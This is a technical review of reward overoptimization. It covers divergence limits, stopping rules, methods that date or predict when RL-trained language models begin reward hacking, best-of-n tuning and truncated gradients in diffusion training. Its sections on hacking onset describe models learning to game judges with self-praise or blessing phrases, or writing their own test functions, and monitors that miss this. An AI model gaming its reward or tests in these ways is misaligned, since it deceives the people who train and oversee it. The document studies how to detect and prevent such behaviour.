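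Kwa and colleagues also prove that light-tailed errors are harmless under a KL penalty if they are independent of true reward. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true reward. Light tails alone therefore don't make a KL budget safe. Clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails but can introduce new errors. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for all losses beyond the clipping limit, however large they are.

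### Limiting the ratio itself

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) − 1.

In the heavy-tailed example, this is about 100 million, while the KL divergence is 0.0003.

Their guarantee uses the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, which must be positive. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations,

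true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

The proof starts by writing the proxy reward as ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, which has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from an increase in true reward.

If ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, but a proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.17.

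Developers can estimate every quantity in this bound, including the correlation, by having people rate samples from the reference policy. χ² is the hardest to estimate because it can depend on very rare outputs. In the heavy-tailed example, the outputs that make χ² large appear once in 100,000 samples, so a smaller sample would probably give an estimate near zero. In the idealized case, theory can provide a limit, because the ratio is capped at exp(kηB) after k updates, which keeps χ² below exp(kηB).

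For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the limit to occupancy measures. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A limit on occupancy measures accounts for the change in glucose. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

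| Type of limit | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as χ² on actions |

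Limiting occupancy measures instead of actions made the largest difference, especially for glucose control. Switching from KL to χ² made little difference when the limit applied only to actions. In RLHF, where a whole response counts as one action, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between the KL runs.

The table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward for each method. The theorem gives a weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights from 1 down to 0.01 standard deviations, and lower for RLHF. The experiments therefore support this type of limit but don't show that theory can set its strength before training.

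## Can the stopping point be found during training?

A developer can find the stopping point during training, but only by measuring quality separately from the proxy or by assuming a limit on the proxy's error, as guaranteed stopping rules do. The proxy is usually still rising when true reward peaks, so a plateau in the proxy comes too late, if it comes at all. Wahi likewise notes, in discussing stopping rules, that true reward may start to fall before the proxy stops improving.

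### How late is a plateau in the proxy?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, give a constructed example in which a single number θ describes how far training has gone:

proxy reward = 1 − e^(−θ)

true reward = 1 − e^(−θ) − 0.15θ

The proxy's gain per unit of θ shrinks as θ grows, while the harm per unit stays constant at 0.15. True reward peaks where the proxy's gain has also fallen to 0.15 per unit, at θ = 1.90. Training reaches this point at about step 10, when true reward is 0.565 and the proxy is 0.847. The proxy continues to rise, reaching 0.969 at step 60.

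A simulation of 400 runs used noise of 0.02 in each measurement and a patience of four, which usually means stopping after four checks without a new best score.

| Stopping rule | Average step | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy measure of true reward | 9.2 | 0.560 |
| Noisy proxy | 19.0 | 0.547 |
| No stopping | 60 | 0.449 |

Stopping on the proxy takes twice as long but lowers true reward by only 0.013, because true reward is nearly flat around its peak. This small reduction depends on the penalty of 0.15, which is arbitrary. With a penalty of 0.45, true reward peaks at step 2. The proxy doesn't change, so a rule based on it would still stop near step 19, where true reward would be about −0.18, which is worse than not training at all.

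The proxy rule also works only because the proxy measurements are noisy. Without noise, every step would set a new record and the run would never stop, so measuring the proxy more accurately would delay the stop.

A real run in the same paper had a similar problem with its validation score. A 120-billion-parameter model was learning to handle requests that needed a tool it didn't have yet. On validation problems similar to its training problems, its score rose from 0.602 to a peak of 0.718 at step 35. On a public benchmark of the same skill, its score peaked at step 15. Each benchmark score came from a single evaluation, so the exact peak is uncertain, but new problems clearly aren't a sufficient check if they are too similar to the training problems.

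### Stopping when a held-out score falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated training curves to test a rule that stops a run when its held-out score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule is meant for companies that run many training jobs at once. About 60% of the simulated RLHF runs were reward-hacking runs, whose quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. The others kept improving.

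| Stopping rule | Hacking runs caught | Share of stopped runs that were hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF run at a fixed point | 100% | 57.1% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| Stop after two falls in the held-out score | 99.3% | 98.3% |

In the simulator, hacking and non-hacking runs had similar training loss curves, so the runs that the loss rule stopped were no more likely to be hacking than RLHF runs in general.

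The savings depended heavily on how often the run was checked. With a check every 5% of the run, the two-fall rule saved 24% of the planned computation, but with a check every 30% it saved less than 1%. Waiting for four falls hardly ever stopped a run, because the default interval of 15% left time for only about three checks after the peak.

These results are probably too optimistic for real training. In the simulation, hacking runs have one peak and healthy runs never decline, so two falls in a row indicate hacking almost by definition. Real quality can level off, and when only noise is left, any three successive checks have a one-in-six chance of showing two falls. The simulation also assumes that the held-out score fairly measures true quality, and getting such a score is the hard part of finding the stopping point.

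A held-out score also becomes less trustworthy the more it guides decisions. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has noise of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will seem about 0.04 better than it is. Wahi therefore recommends a final test set that had no role in choosing the checkpoint. He also distinguishes new test inputs from a new evaluator. New inputs can reveal that a model has memorized particular cases, but if the same biased judge grades them, they won't reveal a shortcut that the judge always rewards.

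### Dating the onset of hacking

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI judge scores responses against a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a judge a known flaw to see when a model began to exploit it. The proxy reward was the judge's ordinary score, which they call the clean reward, plus a 0.5 bonus if the response had a certain feature. Each training run used one such feature, which was particular words, a blessing phrase, self-praise or a fixed structure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions.

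They date the onset of hacking to the first step that meets two conditions:

- The average gap between proxy and clean reward is at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. A gap of 0.10 means that one response in five earned the bonus.
- The feature appears in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with near-perfect proxy scores.

Both measurements are averages over five steps. The thresholds combine into 12 pairs, and the reference onset is the step that the most pairs give.

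| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing phrase | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

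With the same model and the same size of bonus, the latest onset of hacking came seven times as late as the earliest. Hacking never emerged in the other two combinations, which were blessing phrases in instruction following and a fixed structure in health answers. Even within one run, changing the thresholds can move the measured onset, by up to 142 steps for the fixed structure.

The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses had the feature before hacking began. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues found that hacking started later when the ratio was lower. They attribute this to training reinforcing a feature along with the good work it accompanies, much as an exploit can be reinforced because it resembles good behaviour when outputs share parameters. This is plausible, but there are only six runs, and the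 two with the lowest ratios both involve self-praise, so something else about self-praise could have caused the delay.

Onset in this sense also differs from the peak of true reward. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without any flaw to exploit scored 47.4. The model that learned to exploit blessing phrases still scored 43.2 and the one that exploited particular words scored 44.4, while the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. In the two milder cases, hacking removed most of the possible improvement but didn't leave the models worse than before training.

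### Can a detector find the onset?

Ordinary training has no clean reward to compare with the proxy, so Wang and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify when a model began exploiting a shortcut, using only the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy scores. Their own agent compares early and late checkpoints, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is, and narrows the search to the training steps where it spreads.

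The best version of this agent was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed checkpoints missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. Giving them the proxy score as well didn't help.

The agents worked on complete logs after training had ended, so they could use late, obvious examples to recognize early, faint ones. A monitor in a live run would not have those later examples. In most of these runs the shortcut spread quickly after the onset, so a slow alarm could come after it was already widespread. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false alarm rate. At about five cents per log, a developer could afford to run the best agent repeatedly during training, but its accuracy in that setting is unknown.

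### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking before a run starts. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. In their main task, a model solves programming problems and can earn full reward by writing its own test function, which counts in place of real tests.

Instead of a neural network policy, Deng and colleagues' simulator uses three probabilities for each problem, which are the chances that a response is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities. The update rule accounts for how a response to one problem changes the probabilities for all the others. They fitted this rule to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. To predict a run of a 4-billion-parameter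 model, they estimated that model's starting probabilities from samples, without training it, and ran the simulation 100 times to get a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

They tested this on eight training recipes that the simulator had not been fitted to, with ten real runs of each.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
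| The simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator can be more accurate than real runs because runs of the same recipe vary so much that the median of five is a poor estimate. For one recipe, both methods had exactly zero error, probably because hacking never reached half of the responses before the run ended. Without that recipe, the average errors are 13% and 27%.

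Deng and colleagues found cases where models that hacked more often at the start reached the onset later, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. This is partly because GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same problem. If one response in a group of 16 hacks successfully and the other 15 fail, the hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If seven of the others are correct solutions that also earn full reward, it scores only 1.0 above. The same rate of hacking therefore has a stronger effect on problems that the model can't yet solve.

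This fits their finding that hacking tends to start earlier when training begins with easy problems, since the hard problems are then grouped together later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Sampling more responses per problem can also make hacking start sooner. If one in 1,000 responses to a problem is a hack, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

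The simulator may be more useful for choosing a training recipe than for choosing when to stop. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy without hacking was slightly higher before it began.

The step at which half of the responses hack is far too late to stop training. The simulated curves could in principle provide an earlier threshold, but the published accuracy figures are only for the halfway mark. The method also needs reference runs on the same set of problems and a detector that recognizes the hack, so it can't predict an unknown exploit.

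### Tuning best-of-n

Best-of-n is much easier to tune than a training run, because one batch of scored responses is enough to estimate the result for many values of n. Khalaf and colleagues use this in a method called HedgeTune. A developer draws responses from the reference policy and gives each one a proxy score and a true score. The proxy scores are then converted to percentiles, u. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-n has an average true reward of

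∫ r(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At the best n, a small change in n makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For n = 16, the factor in brackets is positive above the 94th percentile and negative below it. Raising n further therefore helps only if the responses in the top 6% are good enough compared with the rest.

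Suppose a response's true reward equals its percentile, except that the top 5% are exploits with a true reward of 0. The equation gives n = 3.9, so the developer should draw four responses. Average true reward is then 0.62, compared with 0.45 for a single response, 0.39 for n = 16 and 0.07 for n = 50.

The true scores have to come from somewhere other than the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues suggest an AI judge or a stronger reward model that is too expensive to use on every response. The tuning needs these scores only once, but it needs enough of them near the top of the ranking. If only the top 0.1% of responses were exploits, the best n would be about 31. A sample of 200 responses would probably contain none of them, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that a larger n is always better.

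The equation can also have a solution at the worst n instead of the best. This happens when true reward falls before it rises, so a developer should check the values on either side.

The same idea applies to a softer form of selection, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a constructed test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, tuning λ raised true reward by about 10% over best-of-n once n reached about 50. With proxies trained on noisy labels, tuning also found the peak in true reward. When a proxy was at odds with true reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy. The tuning used the same gold scores that measured success, so a developer with a weaker judge should expect smaller gains.

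A third version draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra responses. For uniformly distributed scores, this comes within 0.007 nats of exponential tilting at the same average proxy reward. A developer could therefore use samples to estimate how much tilting is safe before training. The estimate would apply to a training run only to the extent that the run follows exact tilting.

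### Refreshing the reward model and continuing

After stopping, a developer can update the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest responses and then resume training, as Wolf and colleagues did. The updated reward model covers the kind of response that the old one scored inaccurately.

In each of the four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. A new proxy trained on these comparisons for five epochs, then the policy trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Nearly every experiment was repeated with eight random seeds.

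Pooling the comparisons from all rounds helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, which had the same amount of data. Policies optimized against it kept a positive gold score at divergences where the first-round policies had fallen below zero. So the benefit comes partly from comparing more recent responses, not only from having more data.

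Combining old and new reward models was less effective. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their parameters did not clearly improve on using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooling the data by the fourth round.

Most methods gained little after the third round, probably partly because the proxy and gold scores were already close by then, which left less to correct. The pool also grows by a smaller proportion each round, doubling in the second but growing by only a third in the fourth.

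Restarting the policy in every round throws away its progress. Continuing from the latest policy would keep that progress, but the stopping point would then matter much more, because overoptimized policies are hard to recover. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping in that case. But they ran all their own rounds for the full 6,000 steps, so they didn't test whether stopping each round at its peak would make it safe to continue.

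## What does a truncated gradient leave out?

Truncation at depth K leaves out of each update the effect that the parameters have through every stage before the last K.

Suppose a computation has T stages. Stage t turns the previous state x_{t−1} into x_t using the shared parameters θ, and the score r depends only on the final state. Let B_t be the rate at which x_t changes with θ at that stage alone, and A_t the rate at which x_t changes with x_{t−1}. The chain rule gives

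dr/dθ = r′(x_T) · Σ A_T A_{T−1} ⋯ A_{t+1} B_t,

summed over t from 1 to T, with one term per stage. Truncation keeps the last K terms. *PERK* (2025), a method for reasoning over long texts, truncates to save memory and accepts slightly less accurate gradients.

The simplest example has one number as its state and one parameter:

x_next = a·x + θ, for 50 stages.

Each stage adds θ once, and each later stage multiplies that contribution by a. The gradient of the final x is therefore 1 + a + a² + … + a⁴⁹, and truncation keeps the first K terms.

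| Multiplier a | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 (full gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.51 | 9.95 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

The last ten stages supply 65% of the gradient when a = 0.9, because the influence of early stages fades, but only 1.4% when a = 1.1, because that influence grows.

In both rows every term is positive, so the truncated gradient has the right sign and is only too small. A higher learning rate makes up for that. An optimizer that normalizes its steps needs no adjustment. In the idealized version of Adam described earlier, θ moves by η per update whether K is 1 or 50. All 50 stages share θ, so raising it by 0.01 raises the final x by 0.0995 when a = 0.9, whichever gradient led to the change.

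The truncated gradient has the same sign as the full gradient only because a is positive. With a = −1.1, the full gradient is −55 but the K = 1 gradient is still 1, so truncated training would move θ in the wrong direction.

### Truncation can change where training ends

With several parameters, truncation usually changes the direction of the update. For example, two 50-stage chains start at zero and follow u_next = 0.9u + θ₁ and v_next = 0.5v + θ₂. Gradient descent adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ from zero until u + v reaches a target of 10. The full gradient points along (9.95, 2), so training mostly raises θ₁. The K = 1 gradient points along (1, 1), so training raises both equally.

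| Gradient used | Final u | Final v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.61 | 0.39 | 10 |
| K = 1 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 10 |

Both runs reach the target, but the truncated run gets four times as much of its score from v, the chain whose memory decays faster. Truncation makes the result worse if the proxy is right about u and wrong about v, and slightly better if the proxy is wrong about u.

Truncation can change where even a single parameter ends up if the objective includes a penalty that acts directly on that parameter. Suppose training maximizes the final x of the a = 0.9 chain minus (c/2)θ². The full gradient is zero at θ = 9.95/c, and the K = 1 gradient is zero at θ = 1/c. Truncation shrinks the reward's gradient about tenfold and leaves the penalty's gradient unchanged, so θ stays closer to its starting point. The penalty is what keeps it there, though, and a developer could get the same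 result by using the full gradient and making c about ten times larger.

*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) constructs a case in which truncation gets the gradient's sign wrong. Each of 23 agents in a row passes half its state to its left-hand neighbour at every step. The parameter θ pushes the ten leftmost agents up and the other 13 down, and the goal is to bring the leftmost agent's state to 1. Raising θ helps at first, but its eventual effect on the leftmost agent is −6θ, so θ has to be negative. Tallec and Ollivier compare this to choosing the daily dose of a drug whose effects change after various delays.

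Training diverged with truncation lengths of 10 and 100, and converged with 200. A signal can cross the row in 23 steps, but a length of 100 still fails because the loss counts every step and the early steps of each segment have little history. If only the final state counted, the gradient would still have the wrong sign for K up to about 40. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, since it only slows the movement in the wrong direction.

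### When is the bias small?

The bias is small when the effect of early stages fades by the end of the chain. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues proved this in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) for problems with two nested levels, where an inner training run of T steps fits the weights w, and an outer loop adjusts a setting λ so that the fitted weights do well on separate data. Each inner training step is one stage of the chain.

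Suppose the inner run uses gradient descent with step size γ, and the inner loss has curvature of at least α and at most β in every direction, with γ no larger than 1/β. The error in the truncated gradient is then at most

(1 − γα)^K / (γα) · G · M,

where G is the size of the outer loss's gradient with respect to the final weights, and M is the largest B among the dropped stages. Each inner step shrinks any earlier difference in the weights by at least a fraction γα, so early influences die out exponentially.

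The scalar chain with a = 0.9 has γα = 0.1 and G = M = 1. At K = 10, the bound is 3.49 and the actual error is 3.44. In one of Shaban and colleagues' test problems, forgetting is slow enough (γα = 0.05) that reducing the bound a hundredfold takes 90 more steps of depth.

If the inner loss has enough curvature only near the last K steps, the theorem replaces 1/(γα) in its bound with 2^(T−K+1). For T = 100 and K = 10, that is about 10²⁷, which makes the bound useless. In an experiment on recognizing handwritten characters from one example each, the error fell exponentially with K when the inner loss included a penalty that supplied curvature, but not without the penalty.

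Shaban and colleagues also proved that even K = 1 can lead to an exact solution, where the true gradient is zero. This requires, among other conditions, that the outer loss not depend directly on λ in a way that conflicts with λ's effect through the weights. When they added a direct term to one test problem, optimization with K = 1 converged to the wrong point, as in the example with the penalty on θ.

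Results in practice were often better than the theory requires. In one test, half the training labels for a set of handwritten digits were wrong, and the outer loop learned how much weight to give each example. Test accuracy was 87.5% at K = 1, 88.1% at K = 5 and 88.3% with the full gradient over 100 steps. The truncated runs came close enough to an exact solution for most purposes, though they didn't reach one.

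Outside such well-behaved problems, a larger K doesn't always reduce bias. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) measured the bias directly in small problems where an outer loop tuned a reinforcement-learning agent's learning rule. Bias generally fell as the truncation length grew, but their results suggest it can rise over part of the range. In a grid-navigation task, the truncation length largely determined which kind of local optimum the outer loop reached.

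For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) likewise bounds the bias only where gradients decay quickly beyond the network's memory. This decay isn't guaranteed across an image generator's denoising steps, so a developer who wants to rely on the bias being small would have to measure how quickly the influence of early steps fades.

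### Random truncation removes the bias

Tallec and Ollivier remedy this by cutting the backward pass at random points and reweighting the terms that survive. At each stage, the pass stops with probability c. Otherwise, the algorithm multiplies the gradient being carried back by 1/(1 − c). A term that reaches back through j stages survives with probability (1 − c)^j and is multiplied by 1/(1 − c)^j, so its weight is correct on average.

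In the scalar chain with a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the two factors cancel and every surviving term equals 1, so the estimate is the number of stages the pass covers. Its average equals the full gradient, 9.95, but its standard deviation is 9.2, which makes single estimates very noisy.

Estimates are far noisier when influences grow. With a = 1.1 and the same c, a typical estimate is about 14, while one pass in 175 covers the whole chain and gives about 102,000. Those rare passes account for half of the average of 1,164. Tallec and Ollivier reduce this noise by making a cut less likely the longer a pass has run, so the correction factors grow more slowly. All five of their runs on the 23-agent problem converged with passes averaging only 16 steps.

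They also trained a network to predict English text one character at a time. Random truncation reached a test error of 1.40 bits per character, against 1.43 for fixed truncation. Fixed truncation had the lower training error, so its bias had not protected the network from overfitting.

Researchers who train neural networks to act as optimizers use another unbiased method, persistent evolution strategies. It perturbs the parameters at random, runs a short segment, and compares the losses under opposite perturbations. Because it keeps a running total of all the perturbations so far, a later loss still counts towards earlier choices. *Celo2* (2026) and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) both use this method. Huang and colleagues found that training remained biased towards early steps even though the gradient was unbiased, because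 each practice run restarted from scratch and later steps got too little practice.

### Short horizons choose learning rates that are too small

Another shortcut is to measure the score sooner. A developer might tune a learning rate by the loss after 100 training steps when the real run will last tens of thousands. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this favours learning rates that are too small, often by orders of magnitude. They used exact gradients of the short-run loss, so the bias came from the objective itself.

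Their explanation uses a noisy quadratic problem, in which the loss is a bowl with steep and flat directions. Each update sees the right curvature but a randomly shifted minimum, which imitates training on small batches. The average loss is

½ Σ hᵢ (θᵢ² + σᵢ²),

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i and σᵢ² is the variance of the shift.

Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and shift variance 1, and another has curvature 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.5, the steep parameter fluctuates around its minimum with a variance of 0.33. Cutting the rate to 0.05 lowers that variance to 0.026, and the loss with it, within a few dozen steps. But the flat parameter now takes 1,386 steps to halve its distance from the minimum instead of 138. A 50-step test would favor the lower rate because it would include most of the drop in variance but little of the harm from slower progress in the flat direction.

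In a version with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (the share of the previous step that carries over into the next) for a 250-step run.

| Schedule | Average loss at step 250 |
|---|---|
| Best choice for the next step only | 63.86 |
| Best constant values | 42.19 |
| Optimized for step 250 | 4.25 |

The one-step schedule soon reduced the learning rate to almost zero, while the optimized schedule kept it high for about 50 steps and then lowered it. Wu and colleagues found that the bias occurs only with both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimized one.

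They then tuned the learning rate for a small network that recognized handwritten digits. The rate followed α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β, and they chose α₀ and β to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β differed by a factor of more than 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. At step 20,000, the training loss under the 100-step schedule was over 1,000 times as high as under the 20,000-step schedule. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network clearly undertrained.

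A short horizon can also bias learning rates upward. When Wu and colleagues looked five steps ahead using the same batch of data for every step, the method produced learning rates so large that training became unstable. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the noise in the lookahead.

The short-run loss is a proxy for the long-run loss, and a developer can overoptimize it. Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, found that short-horizon tuning often gave competitive results only with a very low outer learning rate and hand-picked starting values. These choices stopped the settings from shrinking towards zero. Solving the short-horizon problem properly gave poor results. Their method, which differentiates through about 10,000 training steps, significantly outperformed the short-horizon methods on an image-classification task.

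### Settings that change the destination

Short-horizon bias seems weaker for settings that change which minimum training approaches, such as weight decay and data augmentation, than for the learning rate, which mainly affects how fast training gets there. Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, offer this as a reason why studies of settings like weight decay and data augmentation had not reported the bias.

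In one of their tests, a network first trained on rotated digits and then adapted to digits rotated by about 90 degrees. The outer loop had to find the best rotation for the first phase, using gradients through only one step of the second. The rotations it found were an average of 7.2 degrees from the right answer, after starting up to 45 degrees away. However, the gradient for the first phase assumed that training had nearly converged, so this was not purely a test of a short horizon.

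Momentum doesn't fit the pattern. It doesn't move the minimum, yet *Simple and Effective Gradient-Based Tuning of Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) found no short-horizon bias when learning it. When the method learned momentum and the learning-rate multiplier together, the multiplier even rose at the start of training, the opposite of what we would expect from Wu and colleagues' account.

*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) adjusted learning rate, momentum and weight decay together, looking back over just five training steps. Starting from random settings, this gave an average test error of 0.96 on a small dataset about buildings' energy use, compared with 24 when the settings stayed fixed. Looking back over all 4,000 training steps did no better than using exact five-step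 gradients, though that comparison allowed only 30 adjustments. A short horizon can evidently improve bad settings substantially, even if it wouldn't find the best ones.

Short horizons tend to lead to small learning rates, but that is no reason to expect truncated reward gradients to produce small changes in behaviour. A learning rate affects how fast training moves, whereas reward gradients change the policy's parameters, which determine its outputs. For reward training, this difference matters more than the exact size of the bias.

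### Is the bias a safety margin?

Truncation can look cautious because it often shrinks the gradient, sometimes a thousandfold, and discards the long-range influences that are hardest to estimate. If reward hacking depended on precise coordination across many stages, optimization with a truncated gradient might never find it.

That last possibility is the best case for truncation as a safeguard, but it is an assumption about the proxy. Truncation selects terms by their distance from the output, which need not match where the proxy is wrong. In the two-chain example, the same truncation helped or hurt depending on which chain the proxy scored wrongly. If a reward model overvalues some feature of the final stages, its error would still pass through in full at K = 1. The effect in image models has to be determined by experiment.

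Truncation also doesn't limit the total change. If the reward is the final x in the scalar chain with a = 0.9, a K = 1 gradient raises θ by η at every update. With η = 0.01, x reaches 99.5 after 1,000 updates and 995 after 10,000, and it has no upper bound. K = 1 only delays this growth, since an ordinary full gradient would reach the same values in about a tenth as many updates.

Shaban and colleagues' handwriting experiment shows the same thing in a real network, in a case where more optimization was desirable. After 5,000 outer updates, accuracy was 95.6% at K = 1 and 95.8% with the full gradient. Each K = 1 update took less than a fifth of the time, so they ran 15,000 of them, and accuracy rose to 97.7%. This longer truncated run optimized further than the full-gradient run with about half the computation. If the objective were a flawed proxy, faster updates would make it just as easy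 to overoptimize.

When each stage has its own parameters, truncation guarantees that the parameters of every stage before the last K stay at their starting values under plain gradient descent, because their gradient is exactly zero. The parameters of the later stages can still move as far as the number of updates allows. If all stages share the same parameters, as in the image models described earlier, truncation doesn't freeze any of them.

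## Does truncated backpropagation reduce reward hacking in diffusion models?

Truncation can prevent very deep gradients from breaking a training run, but none of the main experiments shows that it stops a diffusion model from exploiting its reward. Models trained with K = 1 still learn to exploit the reward, and one experiment found more hacking when training covered only the last denoising steps.

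Most of the evidence comes from five methods: DRaFT (Clark and colleagues), AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues), DRTune, SRPO and the video method *Diffusion-DRF*. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced DRTune in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced SRPO in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*.

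| Method | Model | Rewards | Depths compared | Evidence on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Aesthetic predictor, HPSv2, PickScore | K = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 | Inspection of images, score on a second reward model |
| AlignProp | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 | K = 1, 10, 50 and random | Inspection of images, human preferences |
| DRTune | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | Seven, including HPSv2.1 and symmetry | Steps spread over the whole process, or mostly late ones | Inspection of images |
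| SRPO | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1, PickScore | First quarter, last quarter or all noise levels | Human labels and ratings |
| Diffusion-DRF | Wan2.1 (video, 1.3 billion parameters) | Answers from a vision-language model | K = 1 to 4, out of 25 | A separate video benchmark |

HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 are versions of HPS, the human-preference model described earlier. They score a picture given its prompt. The aesthetic predictor rates a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt.

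### Very deep gradients can break training

When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They avoided this by backpropagating through a random number of steps between 0 and 50.

The AlignProp paper cites Tallec and Ollivier's random truncation, which removes the bias by giving extra weight to the terms that remain. AlignProp's published formula adds up the remaining terms without these weights, so its gradient estimate stays biased towards late steps. If every K from 0 to 50 is equally likely, the last denoising step contributes to almost every update, the 25th from the end to about half, and the first to about one in 50.

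This bias may be part of why AlignProp works. In the earlier scalar chain with a = 1.1, where influences grow with distance, the full gradient is 1,164. Choosing K at random without reweighting lowers the average gradient to 241 because the largest terms are rarely included.

Clark and colleagues measured the gradient's size and found that it exploded as K increased. Performance on the aesthetic reward got worse beyond K = 10. The table shows the HPSv2 scores from both projects, though Prabhudesai and colleagues' scores appear to be on a scale ten times larger.

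| Gradient depth | DRaFT, after 10,000 updates | AlignProp, after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.2695 | 2.74 |
| K = 1 | 0.3467 | 2.91 |
| K = 5 | 0.3500 | not tested |
| K = 10 | 0.3431 | 3.14 |
| K = 30 | 0.3116 | not tested |
| K = 50 | 0.3033 | no score given |
| Random, 0 to 50 | not tested | 3.30 |

The two projects' results conflict at K = 1. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that shallow gradients underfit the reward, but Clark and colleagues' K = 1 model gained more than any model in the AlignProp column, even after allowing for the difference in scale. A gradient from a single step can evidently raise the proxy reward substantially, so the K = 1 run in the AlignProp comparison probably needed more updates or different settings.

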